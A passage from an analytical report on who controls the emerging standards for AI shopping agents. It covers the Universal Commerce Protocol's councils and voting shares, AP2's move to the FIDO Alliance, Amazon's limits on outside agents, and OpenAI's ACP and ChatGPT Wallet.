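AP2's list of supporters is longer but no more binding. When Google announced AP2 in September 2025, it described more than 60 organisations as collaborators who would help shape the protocol, but this didn't commit any of them to issue or check a mandate. As described earlier, researchers found no complete public AP2 system, and Google reported using AP2 only in November.

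### Who controls UCP

Universal Commerce Protocol's *Governance* describes the rules from before the April 2026 changes. The Governing Council, the highest body, owns UCP's assets, appoints and removes members of the Tech Council, and can veto the Tech Council's decisions. It must also approve breaking changes, with every member present.

Google and Shopify had one vote each on this council. A third seat was open to another company, but Google cast that seat's vote for the first year, officially to speed up early growth. Because a majority decides, Google could outvote Shopify two to one.

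Google also looks after the `ucp.dev` domain on the council's behalf. Every official capability name is based on that domain.

Stripe joined the Governing Council on 28 April, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol announcements. If it took the open seat, Google's share fell from two votes in three to one in three. UCP also created two more elected seats that day, but its announcements up to late September don't list anyone filling them or specify whether anyone casts votes on behalf of empty seats. If Google held both proxies, it would have three of the five votes.

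#### Ten companies in 16 seats

The Tech Council reviews proposals and votes on the specification. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined on 24 April. The press release lists ten member companies, while UCP's site lists 16 seats. Rijo concluded in *Explaining UCP* that companies had filled only ten of the 16.

In fact, all 16 seats had a holder. *UCP Tech Council Expands*, an article from the team behind the monitoring service UCPChecker, lists them by company. Google and Shopify have four each, and the other eight companies have one each:

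4 + 4 + 8 = 16

The article gives the number of companies as eight in its text but lists ten in its table. Bacudo (2026), in *Amazon, Meta & Microsoft join UCP technical council*, also counts ten.

The expansion changed the balance of votes:

| | Before April | Since 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | 4 |
| Shopify | 4 | 4 |
| Other companies | 4 | 8 |
| Total seats | 12 | 16 |
| Votes needed for a majority | 7 | 9 |

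Before April, Google and Shopify could pass any proposal if they voted together. If the council still decides by simple majority, they now need at least one vote from another company, and the other eight need at least one from Google's or Shopify's members. The two founders have lost real control, though their seats on the Governing Council still give them a say in its veto.

The founders may also influence who gets the other seats. In one version of *Governance*, the whole Tech Council elects these members every six months, while in another only the founding members vote.

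#### What a seat involves

Tech Council members vote and do technical work. Meta's representative had proposed a clearer explanation of card network tokens a week before UCP announced the new members, and Microsoft's representative had corrected documentation. In April the council was debating returns, described in its minutes as an "incredibly complicated domain" because shops differ on deadlines, partial returns and refund methods.

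People without a seat can contribute once they sign a licence agreement. More than 112 people had done so by September, according to Handa's slides, *Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many work for Google or Shopify.

Handa's slides also show 20 companies around the UCP name. All 20 sit on one of UCP's councils, including the hotel and food councils described earlier, so the picture shows who helps write the standard rather than who sells through it. Walmart helped develop UCP but is not among the 20. In a LinkedIn comment, Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, named Walmart as a founding member of the Tech Council, but neither the press release nor UCPChecker's list includes it.

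### The Payments Technical Council

UCP formed a separate council for payments on 2 September. Its eight members include the payment processors Adyen, Global Payments and Stripe, as well as PayPal and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

Visa, Mastercard and American Express aren't members, although all three endorsed UCP in January. Visa and Mastercard lead the FIDO Alliance group working on AP2. This division makes some sense, because UCP leaves proof of a shopper's approval to AP2. But companies that want to combine the protocols will have to follow two organisations with different members.

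Stripe already has a UCP payment handler that lets shops accept cards and Apple Pay at checkout, according to its documentation. Google Pay uses a separate handler. Shops can also list Link, Stripe's wallet, but Stripe's handler can't yet complete Link payments.

### AP2's move to the FIDO Alliance

The FIDO Alliance is best known for passkeys, which let people sign in without a password. Google donated AP2 to the alliance on 28 April 2026 and said the transfer would keep the protocol "platform-agnostic and community-led". Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, described earlier.

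Two groups share the work on AI agents:

| Working group | Task | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Authentication | How people delegate tasks to agents, and how a service recognises a legitimate agent | CVS Health, Google, OpenAI | Amazon, Google, Okta |
| Payments | Specifications for purchases that agents make | Mastercard, Visa | Not announced |

AP2 went to the Payments group. OpenAI and Amazon hold their posts in the other group, so their involvement doesn't show that they plan to use AP2.

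The alliance published supporting statements from 12 companies on its board, including American Express, PayPal and Visa. All 12 favour common standards for agents, but only Google mentions AP2 by name. American Express also used its statement to describe its own developer kit for purchases by agents.

The FIDO Alliance says its members will review and develop the contributions, so its eventual specification may differ from AP2 version 0.2. In April the alliance gave no date for a first draft, according to PPC Land (2026), and it isn't clear whether either group has published a specification since.

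A company with up to 100 employees can join FIDO for $3,250 a year and contribute to specifications, but only members at the $30,250 level or above can chair a group. Moving AP2 to FIDO therefore reduces Google's control but gives more influence to companies that can afford the higher fee.

### Amazon has a seat but restricts outside agents

Amazon blocked AI bots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Huawei in August 2025. In February 2026 it added an Agent Policy to its Business Solutions Agreement. The policy took effect on 4 March and requires AI agents to identify themselves and follow new contract terms. Amazon joined UCP's Tech Council seven weeks later.

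Shopifreaks' *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe Join The Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether Amazon would soon open its store to outside shopping agents. Amazon had not opened it to OpenAI's agents by November. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Amazon stops those agents from buying on its platform. Amazon has also blocked the shopping assistant of Meta, which joined the council on the same day as Amazon.

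Amazon has much to lose from other companies' shopping agents. Amazon says its own shopping assistant, Rufus, reached 300 million users and brought in $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, according to PPC Land. If customers shopped through ChatGPT or Gemini instead, another company would decide which products they saw first.

But Amazon also runs an agent that buys products for its customers from other brands' websites. The feature is called Buy for Me, the same name as Google's, and its selection has grown from 65,000 products to more than half a million. A standard way to place orders would save Amazon from dealing with each website separately.

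In UCP's terms, Amazon is both a business and a platform, and it can adopt the protocol for one role without the other. It could send its own agent to shops that support UCP while refusing other companies' agents on its own site. UCP allows this because it lets each shop choose which platforms to accept.

Amazon's work with FIDO fits the same strategy. FIDO, an authentication group, wants services to be able to tell legitimate agents from unauthorised ones, which would let a store choose which agents to admit.

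Amazon's restrictions are still in some tension with UCP's stated principles, under which council members should promote a more open system and be "agnostic to interests of the companies they represent". An Amazon engineer could vote by those principles while Amazon's retail business keeps its restrictions, and the rules don't require members to use UCP in their own shops.

### Stripe and the Agentic Commerce Protocol

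Stripe sits on three UCP councils. It also co-created UCP's main rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which it published with OpenAI in September 2025. Like UCP, ACP gives agents and shops a common way to exchange orders and payment details, while the shop remains the seller.

ACP supported carts and product catalogs from the start, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's UCP Update* (2026), whereas UCP gained them only in the spring. By March, Search Engine Journal considered UCP close to ACP in functions and ahead in one respect, because ACP had no equivalent of identity linking, which lets shoppers keep their member prices.

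Stripe has good reason to support both ACP and UCP, because it processes payments for shops and can earn money whichever protocol carries the order. Salesforce, which supplies software to online shops, announced ACP support in October 2025 and UCP support five months later. Shops using its software could then reach ChatGPT through ACP and Google through UCP without building either connection themselves.

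#### What happened to Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched ACP together with Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. OpenAI "quickly pivoted away" from the feature and introduced a new way to find and compare products by March 2026, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Google launches Universal Cart that follows you across Search, Gemini, YouTube* says OpenAI shut down Instant Checkout.

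Walmart's poor results with the feature may reflect shoppers' dislike of paying inside a chat rather than a fault in ACP. If so, Google's checkout in Gemini could have the same problem, even though it uses a different protocol.

#### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It started with adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US who use dots, OpenAI's AI agents. A purchase works as follows:

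1. The agent prepares the order, and the shopper reviews the items, the total and the card.
2. The shopper approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID, and OpenAI keeps a record of what they allowed.
3. The card network issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
4. The agent pays with the token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

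OpenAI says businesses can accept the wallet "with their existing systems", so a shop that takes cards online doesn't need to adopt ACP or UCP first. It isn't clear whether the wallet uses ACP in any form, or how actively OpenAI and Stripe still develop the protocol.

This approach reaches more shops in principle, but a website's defences may block the agent by accident, and fraud software may cancel a genuine order. UCP should avoid these problems because shops that use it have agreed in advance to receive orders from software. OpenAI has published instructions for shops and is working with four fraud-prevention companies, as well as Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe, to reduce the problems.

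### Is the industry converging on UCP?

UCP has broad support among the companies that write standards for shopping agents, but the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) group overstated that support in its April press release when it said that "the industry is converging on UCP as the single open standard". PPC Land questioned the claim on the day of the announcement, noting that competing standards remained after the new members joined.

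The best evidence for the claim is software companies have already released. Bacudo reports that Microsoft's Merchant Center accepts product data in UCP's format so that shops can show their products in the Copilot assistant. That gives UCP a use on a large platform other than Google's, though supplying product data is a much smaller step than accepting orders.

Shopify accounts for the largest number of stores. According to UCPChecker, Shopify moved all of its stores to the April release in four days, after which 99.4% of the stores UCPChecker had verified used that version. Originality.ai's May scan, described earlier, found far less support, detecting only 26 sites. The two counts evidently used different samples or tests.

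A count dominated by Shopify is also weak evidence of what individual merchants want. Shopify can switch on a new release for all its merchants at once, and many owners may not know that their shop has a UCP profile. The profiles may also offer few functions. Of 4,024 stores that UCPChecker examined for its April report, only three supported identity linking, the function that Search Engine Journal considered UCP's clearest advantage over ACP.

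Stripe and Salesforce support both UCP and a competing protocol, and Shopify already handles several protocols for its merchants. If a merchant's software company does the technical work, the merchant has little reason to choose one standard, so both could remain in use.

The most important company missing is OpenAI, which has no seat on any UCP council. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and UCP can't be the only shopping standard if it doesn't yet reach them.

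Shopping agents may also be able to buy from many shops without a common standard. In November, OpenAI and Google each gave their agents substitute card numbers that work with existing card systems, and even Google's agent didn't yet use UCP.
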